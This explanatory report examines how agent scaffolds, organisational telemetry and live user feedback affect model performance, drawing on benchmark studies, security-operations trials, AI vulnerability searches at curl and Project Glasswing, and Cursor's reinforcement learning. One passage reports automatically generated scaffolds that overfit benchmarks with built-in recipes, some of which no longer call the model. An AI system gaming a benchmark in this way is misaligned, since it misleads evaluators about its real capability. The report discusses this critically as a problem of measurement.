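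Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used HAL's data, which by then covered 18 models, to study how much scaffolds matter in general. For each scaffold, they plotted the lowest cost at which any model reached a given accuracy. In the most extreme cases, a specialist scaffold reached the same accuracy as the generalist at about one-hundredth of the cost. They equated this to roughly two years of ordinary progress, since the price of a fixed level of performance has been falling about tenfold a year. The comparison doesn't strictly hold the model fixed, because different scaffolds can reach the same accuracy with different models.

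They also ran a regression, a method for estimating how much of the variation in one quantity goes with variation in others. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so they first converted it to log-odds, which stretches the scale near the ends. A rise from 94% to 95% then counts nearly five times as much as one from 50% to 51%. For an agent with accuracy *p*, the starting equation was

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* · ln(cost) + benchmark effect + error

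Cost and benchmark together explained about 52% of the variation, adjusted for the number of terms. Gundlach and colleagues then fitted the equation twice more, once with a separate term for each model and once with a separate term for each scaffold. The scaffold terms improved the fit more than the model terms did.

This result has several weaknesses, most of which Gundlach and colleagues point out.

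- **Few scaffolds.** Most specialist scaffolds ran on only one benchmark, so it is hard to distinguish a good scaffold from an easy benchmark. Starting with the benchmark terms guards against crediting scaffolds with differences between benchmarks, but what remains is often one specialist against one generalist.
- **One baseline.** That generalist is nearly always HAL's own, in which the model has to write Python code for every action. A better one would shrink the scaffolds' share, and one without tools would increase it.
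- **Price.** Better models often cost more, so including cost in the starting equation removes some of what a buyer would credit to the model.
- **Overfitting.** A scaffold written for a benchmark may contain knowledge that is useless elsewhere.

Overfitting can be severe when a program writes the scaffold. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) examines methods that improve a scaffold automatically by trying many versions. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, 89% of the gains came from overfitting, even though they carried over to held-out tasks. Some of the new scaffolds had fixed recipes for solving the tasks, which were all built in the same way, and the most extreme ones no longer called the model at all.

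In Starace's study, Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher on the harder questions in its best scaffold than in its worst, excluding spoiled runs. But the worst scaffold had different tools from the other two, with a web browser instead of a search tool, so we can't attribute the whole gap to how the scaffolds organised the work.

### A famous gap that mostly closed

Opus 4.5's two scores on SWE-bench Pro, 9.5 points apart, have become a standard example of how much a scaffold can change results. The lower score, 45.9%, comes from Scale AI, which made the benchmark and ran the model in a scaffold called SWE-Agent. Quesma (2026) lists the higher score, 55.4% in Claude Code, as self-reported. Augment has since tested the same model in three commercial products, including its own, and *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), tested it in Terminus-2,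 a scaffold that gives the model only a command line.

| Scaffold | Tester | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent | Scale AI | 45.9% |
| Claude Code | Augment | 49.8% |
| Cursor | Augment | 50.2% |
| Terminus-2 | CAIS | 51.4% |
| Auggie | Augment | 51.8% |
| Claude Code | self-reported | 55.4% |

Claude Code's two scores in the table are almost 6 points apart. In Augment's test it did slightly worse than the bare command line did in CAIS's, even though CAIS had blocked ways of looking up the published fix. Augment benefits when its competitors score low. With 731 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the four scores in the middle of the table are hard to tell apart. The original comparison seems to combine a weak result for SWE-Agent with a favorable one for Claude Code.

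Scaffolds made more difference to OpenAI's models. In CAIS's tests, GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% with the bare command line and 54.7% in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The smallest version, GPT-5.4 nano, went from 37.4% to 52.1%. The gap between the two models shrank from 13.1 points to 2.6, so a buyer who saw only the command-line results would underestimate how well nano performs in Codex.

### Studies that found small differences

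METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the two commercial agents with METR's own general-purpose scaffolds, measuring how long a task each model could complete half the time. When METR resampled its results, Claude Code outperformed a simple loop in 50.7% of cases with Opus 4.5, and Codex came out ahead in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens hardly changed its result.

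METR's explanation is that people mostly use these products interactively, checking on the agent as it works, whereas METR's tasks have no user. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered to do more work, though there was no user to respond. A product could therefore be more useful to an engineer than its benchmark results suggest.

Vats and Golev reported at an ICML 2026 workshop that the model Qwen 3.6 Plus processed about 40 times as many tokens per solved task in OpenCode as in Goose (1.15 million versus about 28,000), but it solved almost the same share of tasks, 48% in one and 50% in the other.

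Liu and Han's study is the best controlled, because they also reran the same model in the same scaffold. On 45 hard tasks, a rerun typically changed 13% of the outcomes from success to failure or the reverse. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%. On their larger set of 447 tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between scaffolds.

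### Why the studies disagree

Most of the large gaps come from comparing a good scaffold with a poor or unsuitable one. Donahue collected 64 pairs of scores, each for one model in two scaffolds, and found a median gap of 16 points. The median was 31 points on the small SWE-bench, where specialist scaffolds were compared with the generalist one, and 8 on a test of web browsing, where the scaffolds had become more alike. For some of the pairs, Donahue chose each model's lowest- and highest-scoring systems, which guarantees a large gap. Liu and Han, by contrast, compared three finished products that many people use.

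In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the measured effect of scaffolds depended heavily on which models and scaffolds they chose. They ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks, and scores varied 7.8 times as much between scaffolds as between models. But they had picked models with similar scores, and their scaffolds ranged from one without retries or checks to one that had both and could return to an earlier state after an error. More similar scaffolds and less similar models would have given a much lower ratio. Zhang and colleagues say they don't claim the figure is universal.

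Researchers may also connect one scaffold to a benchmark more carefully than another. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A tester who didn't know the connection was minimal could easily blame the low score on the scaffold's design or the model.

Small samples also make differences between scaffolds hard to interpret. Vats and Golev's largest difference in success rates, 8 points, has a 95% interval from 0 to 18 points, so it is compatible with either no effect or a large one. Even with several hundred tasks, a single run can be misleading. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice on their larger set. In the first run, the three scaffolds finished within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent fell 3.4 points behind OpenCode, which would have counted as statistically significant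 on its own. With both runs combined, no difference was significant.

Some studies measure accuracy and others cost, and a scaffold can change one without the other. Every call to the model sends the earlier conversation again, so a scaffold that keeps more of it uses more tokens on the same work. The bill grows more slowly than the token count because developers charge much less for cached text, which they have recently processed and stored. Liu and Han found that two developers charged 3.3% and 28.7% of the normal rate for cached text. If 95% of one scaffold's input were cached at the lower rate and all of another's were charged at full price, the first could use 40 times as many tokens and cost only about three times as much. The cost differences that Liu and Han measured ranged from under 10% to a factor of four. HAL's cost figures leave out the discount for cached text, which probably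 inflates some of the cost gaps that Gundlach and colleagues found.

Differences in how full the context window gets explain another part of the disagreement. Lewis found a large effect with a small window and almost none with a large one. Most benchmark tasks now fit comfortably into the windows of leading models, so a scaffold that manages context badly may not lower scores. Work that goes on for days would fill even a large window, and the same scaffold could do much worse there.

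Like Starace, Donahue found no sign that scaffolds matter less as models improve, at least for models released up to October 2025. Liu and Han found very small differences between scaffolds for the much newer Opus 5.5, but the scaffolds they tested were all good. A scaffold can still hold back a leading model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold, where it keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. In a scaffold that preserved its reasoning and condensed long conversations, it scored 99.9% and cost less.

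### When the best scaffold depends on the model

Suppose two models each attempt the same tasks in two scaffolds. One scaffold is a simple loop, and the other makes the model write a plan before it starts.

| | Simple loop | Loop with a plan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 64% | 67% |
| Model B | 62% | 72% | 67% |
| Average | 66% | 68% | 67% |

Model A might stick to its plan after the plan has stopped making sense, while model B loses track of the task without a plan. A leads by 8 points in one scaffold and B leads by 8 in the other, so the models' averages are exactly equal. The scaffolds' averages differ by only 2 points. About 94% of the variation in the table comes from the interaction between model and scaffold. An evaluation can therefore find that neither choice has much effect on average, even though the choice of scaffold is important for any particular model.

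Which scaffold works better can depend on the model, though the evidence is mixed. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models browsed the web better in a scaffold called Browser-Use and OpenAI's models better in one called SeeAct. Liu and Han found that OpenCode scored 9 points lower than mini-SWE-agent with one model and 14 points higher with another, although the two comparisons used different sets of tasks. Some reported reversals are noise. Zhang and colleagues count six changes of rank in nine comparisons, but in one scaffold Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.4 by 59.0% to 58.5%, a difference of one success in 200 attempts.

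A model that trails others can overtake them when they all use the same improved scaffold. *MemoHarness* (2026) describes a method that improves a scaffold by learning from past runs. Its developers tuned a scaffold with GPT-5.3-Codex and then gave it, unchanged, to six other models. All six improved on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, but by very different amounts. The open-weight GLM-5 rose from 50.0% to 73.3%, overtaking Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro even though they had also improved.

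### Training a model inside its own scaffold

Developers can also fit the model to the scaffold. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. If all the attempts use one scaffold, the model learns that scaffold's tools and quirks along with how to do the tasks.

*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) splits a model's result in a given scaffold into two parts:

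result = ceiling − mismatch

The ceiling is the best score any model could get in a given scaffold, and the mismatch is how far this model falls short of it. Training in a fixed scaffold can only reduce the mismatch, while a new scaffold can change both. For example, if the old scaffold has a ceiling of 80 and a mismatch of 10, the model scores 70. If a new scaffold raises the ceiling to 82 but the mismatch to 30, the score drops to 52 and the new scaffold looks like a mistake. But if further training brings the mismatch below 12, the model scores higher than it did in the old scaffold. Something similar happened in an experiment with web pages, where the new scaffold let a model request several clicks at once. The model did worse with it before training, but afterward did better than a model that had spent the extra training in the old scaffold.

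Other experiments confirm that some of what a model learns is tied to the scaffold. *CoTrace* (2026) describes training that improved a model and its scaffold together. Two versions of the trained model solved 10 and 12 more tasks than the original on the benchmark used during development. On a different benchmark, in a scaffold they had not trained with, the gains largely disappeared. One version solved an average of 18.3 of 89 tasks, against 18.7 for the original. The change of benchmark could account for part of the loss. Liu and Han also cite a study in which models trained on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while models without this training varied far less.

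Training a model in several scaffolds helps it perform in others. *Harness-S* (2026) describes a model trained in variants of one scaffold that kept its advantage over models trained in other ways when run in Claude Code and another agent, OpenClaw. It still scored lower in both than in its original scaffold.

It is less clear how much the leading companies gain from this. OpenAI says it trains its models with the same handling of reasoning and long conversations as in ChatGPT and Codex. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic could train Claude in Claude Code, adjust Claude Code to suit Claude, and gain an advantage that others couldn't easily reproduce, even with a copy of the scaffold, but they say their data can't show that this is happening. Donahue treats the CORE-Bench results as evidence that it is, because three Claude models scored 18 to 36 points higher in Claude Code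 than in the specialist scaffold. But Claude Code could simply be a better scaffold for that work, whatever the model. Testing this would require running other companies' models in Claude Code too.

Liu and Han compared scaffolds for software repairs and found little sign that models do especially well in their own developer's scaffold. Opus 5.5 scored 2.0 points higher in Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also scored 1.6 points higher, even though DeepSeek did not design Claude Code. The two Qwen models did slightly worse in Claude Code. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the 45 hard tasks in DeepSeek's own scaffold, compared with 19 to 23 in others. Outsiders don't know which scaffolds each developer used in training, and a model trained in many may not be especially suited to any one. The experiments show that training can fit a model to a particular scaffold, but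 the evidence that this gives the leading developers' products a large advantage is still weak.

### Two fair ways to compare models

To find out how models will perform in use, Gundlach and colleagues recommend running them all in the scaffold that people will actually use. To find out the most each model can do, they recommend trying it in several scaffolds and taking its best result. The company with the login page needs the first kind of test. A government agency that wants to know whether a follower's model can build a working attack needs the second, since an attacker can choose any scaffold.

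Testing with a standard scaffold that nobody uses doesn't answer either question well, but it does stop developers from picking conditions that favor their own models. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both the standard scaffold and the one that preserves reasoning. Readers can see which scaffold produced each score, so they can avoid comparing one model's standard result with another's result from the more favorable scaffold.

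Running both models in the company's existing scaffold reflects the company's current conditions, but it may favor the old model. If engineers have spent a year adjusting the scaffold to that model, it will suit the new one less well. This is a real disadvantage of switching, but some of it may be temporary, as it was for GLM-5.2 at Funnel. A first-day test would miss this, so the company should test again after a few weeks of adjustment and apply any general improvements to the old model's setup too.

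Comparing models by their best results is fair only if each gets equal effort. Suppose a model is equally good in three scaffolds and each measured score has a standard error of 2 points. The highest of the three scores will, on average, be about 1.7 points too high by chance. An equally good rival tested in only one scaffold will therefore seem to be behind. Choosing each model's scaffold on one set of tasks and scoring the model on another corrects this bias. It doesn't correct for a scaffold full of recipes for one benchmark, like those in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, because such a scaffold will also do well on held-out tasks built in the same way.

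## Operational telemetry: evidence from security teams

Connecting a model to a company's records helps only if the records contain something useful. The best evidence on this comes from security teams, whose work is largely reading telemetry. Microsoft, Google and others have studied the effects of using language models for that work, but most of their studies measure a whole product, so they can't isolate how much of the benefit comes from the records.

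### How a security operations centre works

A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that watches an organisation's computers and accounts for signs of attack. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) describes the usual process. Computers and networks log their activity. Monitoring software searches the logs with fixed rules and statistical models, and raises an alert when something looks suspicious. It groups related alerts into an incident, which an analyst investigates and closes.

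One night, the server at the company with the login page logs 300 failed logins to a sales manager's account, and a rule turns them into an alert. An hour later, the account downloads far more files than usual, which triggers a second alert. The software combines the two alerts into one incident, and an analyst has to decide whether an intruder has the manager's password. If so, the analyst locks the account and works out what the intruder took. If the manager was only backing up files, and the failed logins came from a phone that still had an old password, the analyst closes the incident as a false positive. The software stores the analyst's decision in either case.

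Incidents usually arrive faster than analysts can deal with them. Bono and colleagues cite an estimate that as many as 67% go unresolved.

### What an organisation's own records add

Neither alert shows whether there is an intruder, but the company's other records might. Its logs show where the manager usually logs in from. Its list of machines and their owners (the asset list) may show that the failed logins came from the manager's own phone. Its past verdicts may show that analysts close the same pair of alerts as false positives every quarter, when the sales team backs up its files. Without these records, a model would have to guess, even if it knew everything published about security.

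Benchmarks rarely test defensive security work. Of the fifteen or so cyber benchmarks Epoch AI collected, only one, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, is explicitly about defence. In it, models write rules for detecting attacks in logs, but those logs don't come from the company choosing a model.

*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* describes an agent that Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou built while working as junior analysts in a university's security operations center (SOC). They connected gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to the SOC's logs, its asset list and some public databases. In one case, an alert reported that a computer at the university had contacted a suspicious website. The agent looked the site up in a public database, where 17 of 95 security products had flagged it. It then searched three internal sources to find the device that had made the connection and its owner.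 The agent could tell from public information that the website was probably malicious, but it needed the university's records to identify the computer to disconnect.

A model that has the right record can still misjudge an alert if it doesn't read the record. Another alert warned of a possible attack on a web server. The agent trusted the alert's label and the sender's bad reputation, and recommended isolating the server. An analyst then told it to check the traffic. The supposed attack was a request for an image with "Reverse" in its file name, and the agent changed its verdict to a likely false positive.

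Banstola and colleagues timed themselves on eight tickets, handling each both by hand and with the agent. They report that the agent cut the time by about 40%, though their individual times add up to 105 minutes by hand and 68 with the agent, a saving of 36%. The agent saved 56% when the researcher had already done the ticket by hand but only 4% when the agent went first, because whoever handles a ticket a second time already knows the answer. The researchers acknowledge that eight tickets, handled by the people who built the tool, are weak evidence. They also had the same records with and without the agent, so their times don't measure what the records contributed.

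AACT, a system that Banstola and colleagues cite, better illustrates the value of analysts' past verdicts. It learned from them to recognise and hide harmless alerts, which cut the workload by more than 60% in a working SOC.

A security operations center keeps its own records when it changes models, but a company that sells security software can learn from many customers at once. Microsoft trained one of its alert-sorting systems on telemetry from its Defender products. A rival with an equally good language model may have much less such data.

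The university's SOC doesn't let its data leave the network, so Banstola and colleagues could not use a closed model that runs on its developer's servers. For confidential records like these, an open-weight model that trails on benchmarks may well be more useful than a leading closed model, because it can run inside the network.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that a SOC's software examines a million events, of which 100 belong to real attacks. Its detector catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless events. The number of false alarms is

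0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 10,000

so only 90 of about 10,090 alerts, or 0.9%, are real. At five minutes per alert, one analyst would need about 21 working weeks to check them all.

More generally, let π be the fraction of events that are attacks, *d* the fraction of attacks that the detector catches, and *f* the fraction of harmless events that it wrongly flags. Then

share of alerts that are real = *d*π / (*d*π + *f*(1 − π))

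When attacks are this rare, the false-alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate. Raising *d* from 90% to 99% catches nine more of every 100 attacks but leaves the share of alerts that are real at about 1%. Cutting *f* from 1% to 0.1% raises that share to about 8%.

An ordinary benchmark can easily miss a difference in false alarm rates. Suppose a test contains 500 attacks and 500 harmless events, and two models each catch 90% of the attacks. Model A wrongly flags 1% of harmless events and model B flags 0.1%. On average, A scores 94.5% and B scores 94.95%, a difference of less than five questions in a thousand. In a security operations center that processes a million harmless events, A raises 10,000 false alarms and B raises 1,000.

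Local records can make up for a weaker model. If the asset list and past verdicts let A dismiss nine in ten of its false alarms without losing any real ones, A with the records raises as many false alarms as B without them. If both models have the records, B probably stays ahead, but the size of its lead depends on which alarms the records remove. The gap narrows if they mostly remove alarms that B would never have raised.

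### Studies of analysts at work

Microsoft has studied its own product, Security Copilot, which summarises incidents, suggests responses and turns plain-language requests into log searches. Bono and colleagues used records of 95,522 incidents to compare 89 organisations that adopted it in 2024 with 88 similar ones that did not. They subtracted the change in incident resolution time among non-adopters from the change among adopters, to cancel out anything that affected both groups equally.

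The adopters were 3% slower than the other organisations in the first month, 13% faster in the second and 30% faster from the third month on. Only the last result was statistically significant, and barely so (*p* = 0.049). Given its standard error, the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half.

The organisations also chose whether to adopt Copilot. Bono and colleagues point out that a SOC with a bigger budget might buy Copilot and also hire more analysts, and that the organisations with the most to gain are the most likely to buy it. Both groups already used Microsoft's software to collect and combine their alerts. The study therefore estimates the effect of adding an AI product to existing telemetry, and doesn't measure how much telemetry improves a model.

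*Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 378 adopters, examined whether analysts had to reopen incidents they had closed. By the third month, adopters were 68% less likely to reopen an incident, but that figure excludes organisations that reopened more than 80% of their incidents. With those organisations included, the reduction was 19% and no longer statistically significant.

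*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) avoided self-selection by assigning analysts to groups at random. The trial tested another Microsoft product, an agent that sorts the suspicious emails employees report. Each of 167 outside analysts judged 25 emails from a collection of 93, of which 11 were malicious. One group worked without the agent. A second group saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it considered malicious listed first. A third group saw the emails in the same order but didn't know that an agent had produced it.

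In normal use, the product closes the emails it judges harmless, so analysts never see them. This way, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without it. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to the shorter queue and 17% to the verdicts and explanations. Much of the gain comes from malicious emails being rare. When 12% of emails are malicious, a perfect filter shortens the queue to about an eighth of its length. If 30% were malicious, analysts with the agent would find 2.0 to 2.6 times as many per minute.

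The figure of 6.5 also depends on the agent making no mistakes, and it made none on the 93 emails. Bono planted some mistakes to see how analysts would respond. When the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw its verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working alone. Bono concludes that there is little point in showing analysts the emails the agent has cleared, since they will mostly agree with it. Skipping those emails saves a lot of time, but it leaves nobody to catch the attacks the agent misses.

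The trial separates the effect of the filter from that of the explanations, but it doesn't isolate the effect of telemetry. The analysts worked from a folder of material about each email, and Bono did not test a version of the agent with less data.

Google's experiment shows more directly what a model does with detailed records. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) recruited 18 of the company's analysts and used 50 real incidents from 2022 and 2023. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash everything in each incident's file except the final summary and had it write its own. In 211 side-by-side comparisons, analysts preferred the original human summary 61% of the time. They said the model had left out important details in 35% of cases and got facts wrong in 42%. In one summary, it gave an incident's internal codename as the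 name of the malware. The file may not have explained the difference, which a colleague would have known.

Kramer and colleagues note that leading models score above 90% on some tests of security knowledge, so a model can evidently score well on such tests and still misreport an incident. Gemini 1.5 Flash was small even by 2024 standards, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes.

The model was more useful for first drafts. When analysts edited its summaries, two other analysts preferred the edited version in 77% of comparisons and the original in 11%. Editing a draft took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, but the difference could have been due to chance. The model always had the full file, so the experiment didn't measure how much worse it would have done without one.

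The longest trial has no comparison group. CSIRO (2025), Australia's national science agency, analysed ten months of data from SOCs that the security company eSentire runs in Ireland and Canada. The 45 analysts asked GPT-4 more than 3,000 questions, or about seven each per month. They mostly wanted help interpreting technical data, editing text and analysing malware code. Only 4% of requests asked for a direct answer, such as whether something was malicious. CSIRO takes this to mean that analysts prefer to make their own decisions with a model's support. Analysts may also have doubted that GPT-4 had enough information to judge.

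| Study | Who ran or funded it | What differed between the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Bono and colleagues, live operations | Microsoft, which sells the product | AI product or none, with Microsoft's telemetry in both |
| Bono, phishing trial | Microsoft, which sells the product | the agent's filter and its explanations |
| Kramer and colleagues | Google, which made the model | who wrote the summary |
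| CSIRO | CSIRO and eSentire | nothing, since it only recorded use |
| Banstola and colleagues | US National Science Foundation and Office of Naval Research | agent or none, with the same records in both |

None of these studies ran the same model with and without an organisation's records. A SOC could run this test on incidents it has already closed. It would give two models only the alerts, then add the logs, the asset list and the verdicts on earlier incidents one at a time, comparing the models' answers at each step with its analysts' final verdicts. The results would show how much each kind of record helps and whether the records narrow or widen the gap between the models.

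### The dispute over finding software flaws

Security teams also look for flaws in software before attackers find them. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to Mythos Preview for this purpose. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for their use of the model.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort argues that the system around a model matters more than the model. Fort has an interest in the answer as chief scientist at AISLE, a company that sells such a system. Fort divides the work into choosing which code to examine, spotting a flaw, checking that it is real, and repairing it. AISLE took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight models, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, recognised a serious flaw in the operating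 system FreeBSD.

Only one of the eight models fully explained a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. Another model, which had correctly judged the severity of the FreeBSD flaw, called the OpenBSD code robust. Fort concludes that no single model is best at security work, because the ranking changes from task to task.

Critics replied that AISLE had already done much of the work by isolating the code. In the discussion of *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, one reader compared this to removing nearly all of the haystack before asking someone to find the needle. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* adds that AISLE gave the models hints about what to look for. Fort acknowledges both points and calls the results an upper bound on what these models would achieve by themselves. He replies that a well-designed system isolates the code too, and AISLE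 has found flaws in whole programs, with more than 180 confirmed by outsiders. But the test of eight models left out the search for the relevant code, so it supports only the claim that small models can recognise some serious flaws once something else has found the right place.

The other objection concerns false alarms. After publication, a reader gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. AISLE then ran six models three times each on the original and repaired code. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only one model was right every time.

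In a program with 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, a model that flags all ten and two-thirds of the rest would produce 6,660 false alarms. The false-alarm rate in real use would probably be lower, because repaired code resembles flawed code more closely than most code does, but even a rate of 1% would produce about ten false alarms for every real flaw.

Fort sees the false alarms as further support for the argument, since the surrounding system has to catch them. But catching them means telling real flaws from imaginary ones, and a stronger model may be better at that. Epoch AI found that users of Mythos Preview reported few false alarms. It attributes this partly to the model's skill at developing exploits, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. If so, a better model can do some of the checking that would otherwise require a better system or more staff.

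Epoch found Mythos Preview's lead in discovering flaws much less clear than its lead in developing exploits. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The increase could reflect a better model, but spending on the search also rose sharply, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The best models had also saturated every available benchmark for discovery. Determining how much of the increase came from the model rather than the spending would require giving an older model the same budget and the same code.

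### What happened at curl

The open-source program curl, which transfers data over the internet, has more than 20 billion installations. Its maintainers publish their verdicts on the reports they receive, so outsiders can compare what different AI systems claimed with what the maintainers accepted. The table covers four searches in 2026.

| Month | Search | Issues reported | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
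|---|---|---|---|
| May | Mythos Preview | 5 | 1 |
| June | security engineer working with OpenAI | 22 | 1 within about a week |
| August | AISLE | 29 | 6 by the next release |
| November | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 45 | 5 |

The May and November figures count only what the AI system labelled as vulnerabilities, while the June list includes issues of varying severity. The maintainers were still checking some of the June and August reports when these counts were published.

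In *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, says that three of the first search's five findings were false positives, one was an ordinary bug and one was a low-severity vulnerability. He saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier tools. But the easier problems were already gone, because scans by AISLE, OpenAI's Codex Security and another company had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months.

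Epoch suggested that earlier tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found, but other vulnerabilities remained. According to SecurityWeek, the June release fixed 18, which people found after the Mythos result drew attention to curl. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced another 22 for October, one of them high severity. The single finding in May therefore can't mean that the code was nearly free of flaws.

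The best evidence for Fort's argument came in August. On 24 August Stenberg wrote that neither Mythos nor Codex Security could find anything more in curl. AISLE then searched the same program and sent 29 reports, six of which the maintainers soon confirmed as low-severity vulnerabilities (Fort, 2026, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*). Stenberg wrote in his newsletter *Daniel's week* of 5 September 2026 that most of the reports still waiting for a verdict also came from AISLE. This is good evidence because curl is a real program, its maintainers decided which reports were valid, and Stenberg had published the rivals' null result before AISLE reported anything.

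The comparison still doesn't separate the effect of the system from that of the model, because Fort doesn't name the models or give the budget behind AISLE's search. AISLE had also worked on curl for longer. By the time curl stopped paying for bug reports, its maintainers had credited AISLE with 24 code changes and five vulnerabilities. AISLE therefore had a record of which reports the maintainers accepted, much as a SOC has its analysts' past verdicts. That may have helped in August, but nobody has measured by how much.

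Even a good report takes time to check. By late May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, about twice the 2025 rate, and Stenberg was spending most of his working time on them. The maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July so they could rest.

### Findings and fixes in Project Glasswing

The same shortage of human attention affects Glasswing as a whole. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and that verifying, disclosing and patching them was now the slow part. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reports that Anthropic had by then passed 1,596 findings to open-source projects, which had fixed 97. That is 6% of the findings the projects had received, but less than 1% of all the flaws found.

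VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public list of findings in open-source software had reached 37,966 by November, with 217 marked as fixed. Nearly 12,000 of the findings, but only 15 of the fixes, had been added since September. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) checks VulnCheck's criticism against Anthropic's figures and accepts only part of it. The public list leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own software and fix quietly. These flaws may account for much of the difference between the list and the 129,000 verified flaws reported in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Since outsiders can't see the partners' fixes, they can't calculate a success rate for the whole project.

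VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are true positives. The November search at curl suggests that such a figure could be accurate but misleading. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that 41 of the 45 supposed vulnerabilities (91%) were real problems of some kind. But the maintainers, who had recently raised their standard for what counts, classed 36 of the 41 as ordinary bugs and only five as vulnerabilities.

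Stenberg adds that AI systems tend to find problems no user has ever run into. A model can detect a possible fault from the source code, but it may be unable to determine whether the fault matters, because the code doesn't record how people use the program.

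## User feedback loops: what developers learn from live use

A developer with a popular product can see how people react to its model's answers, which the original training data don't show, and use those reactions to train the next version. This training changes the model itself, unlike a better scaffold or a company's logs. A rival with equal benchmark scores but fewer users has less feedback to learn from.

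### From a reaction to a new version

Cursor, a company that sells a code editor with built-in AI, trains its coding agent, Composer, in a loop of this kind. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the steps:

1. Cursor serves the current version to users.
2. The editor records what they do with its work, such as keeping an edit or sending a complaint.
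3. Cursor converts these reactions into a reward, a number that is higher for better behaviour.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely.
5. It runs the new version through a set of tests to check that nothing has become noticeably worse.
6. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

One cycle uses billions of tokens of user interactions and takes about five hours.

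The choice of reward largely determines what the model learns. Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, predicts what a programmer will do next and can show a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified reward for it: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

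0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so the model scores highest by making no suggestion when *p* is lower.

The method needs users' reactions to the model that Cursor is currently training. After an update, the model makes different suggestions, so the old reactions are a less reliable guide to how it should change next. Cursor therefore releases each new version of Tab quickly and collects fresh reactions, which takes one and a half to two hours.

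Code completion suits this method because users clearly accept or reject nearly every suggestion. Chatbot users often give no reaction, or only a vague comment on the whole answer. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) adds that when a comment differs greatly from the model's prediction, the model can't distinguish a user's mistake from information the model lacks.

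Developers can learn more from how users correct a model's output than from the fact that they rejected it. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code completion model on code that programmers at Tencent Cloud had finished themselves. Their software records the text on either side of the cursor, waits until the programmer moves on, and then collects the code that is now between the two. A second model trims this code to a piece that a person could check in seconds, and the completion model learns to produce that piece. The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Some of the increase may come from the trimming, since short suggestions are easier to accept than long ones.

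### Why simulation is not enough

Developers train coding agents mainly in simulated environments. A simulation of the login page repair would contain a copy of the code, a working server and some tests. The engineer who asked for the repair is much harder to simulate. She may have forgotten to mention that the company is about to replace its password system, or she may reject a correct change because it touches too many files.

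Jackson and colleagues consider the user the hardest part of the environment to reproduce. Another model can play the user, but it will make mistakes about what real people want, and the agent will learn those mistakes. Training on live interactions avoids this problem.

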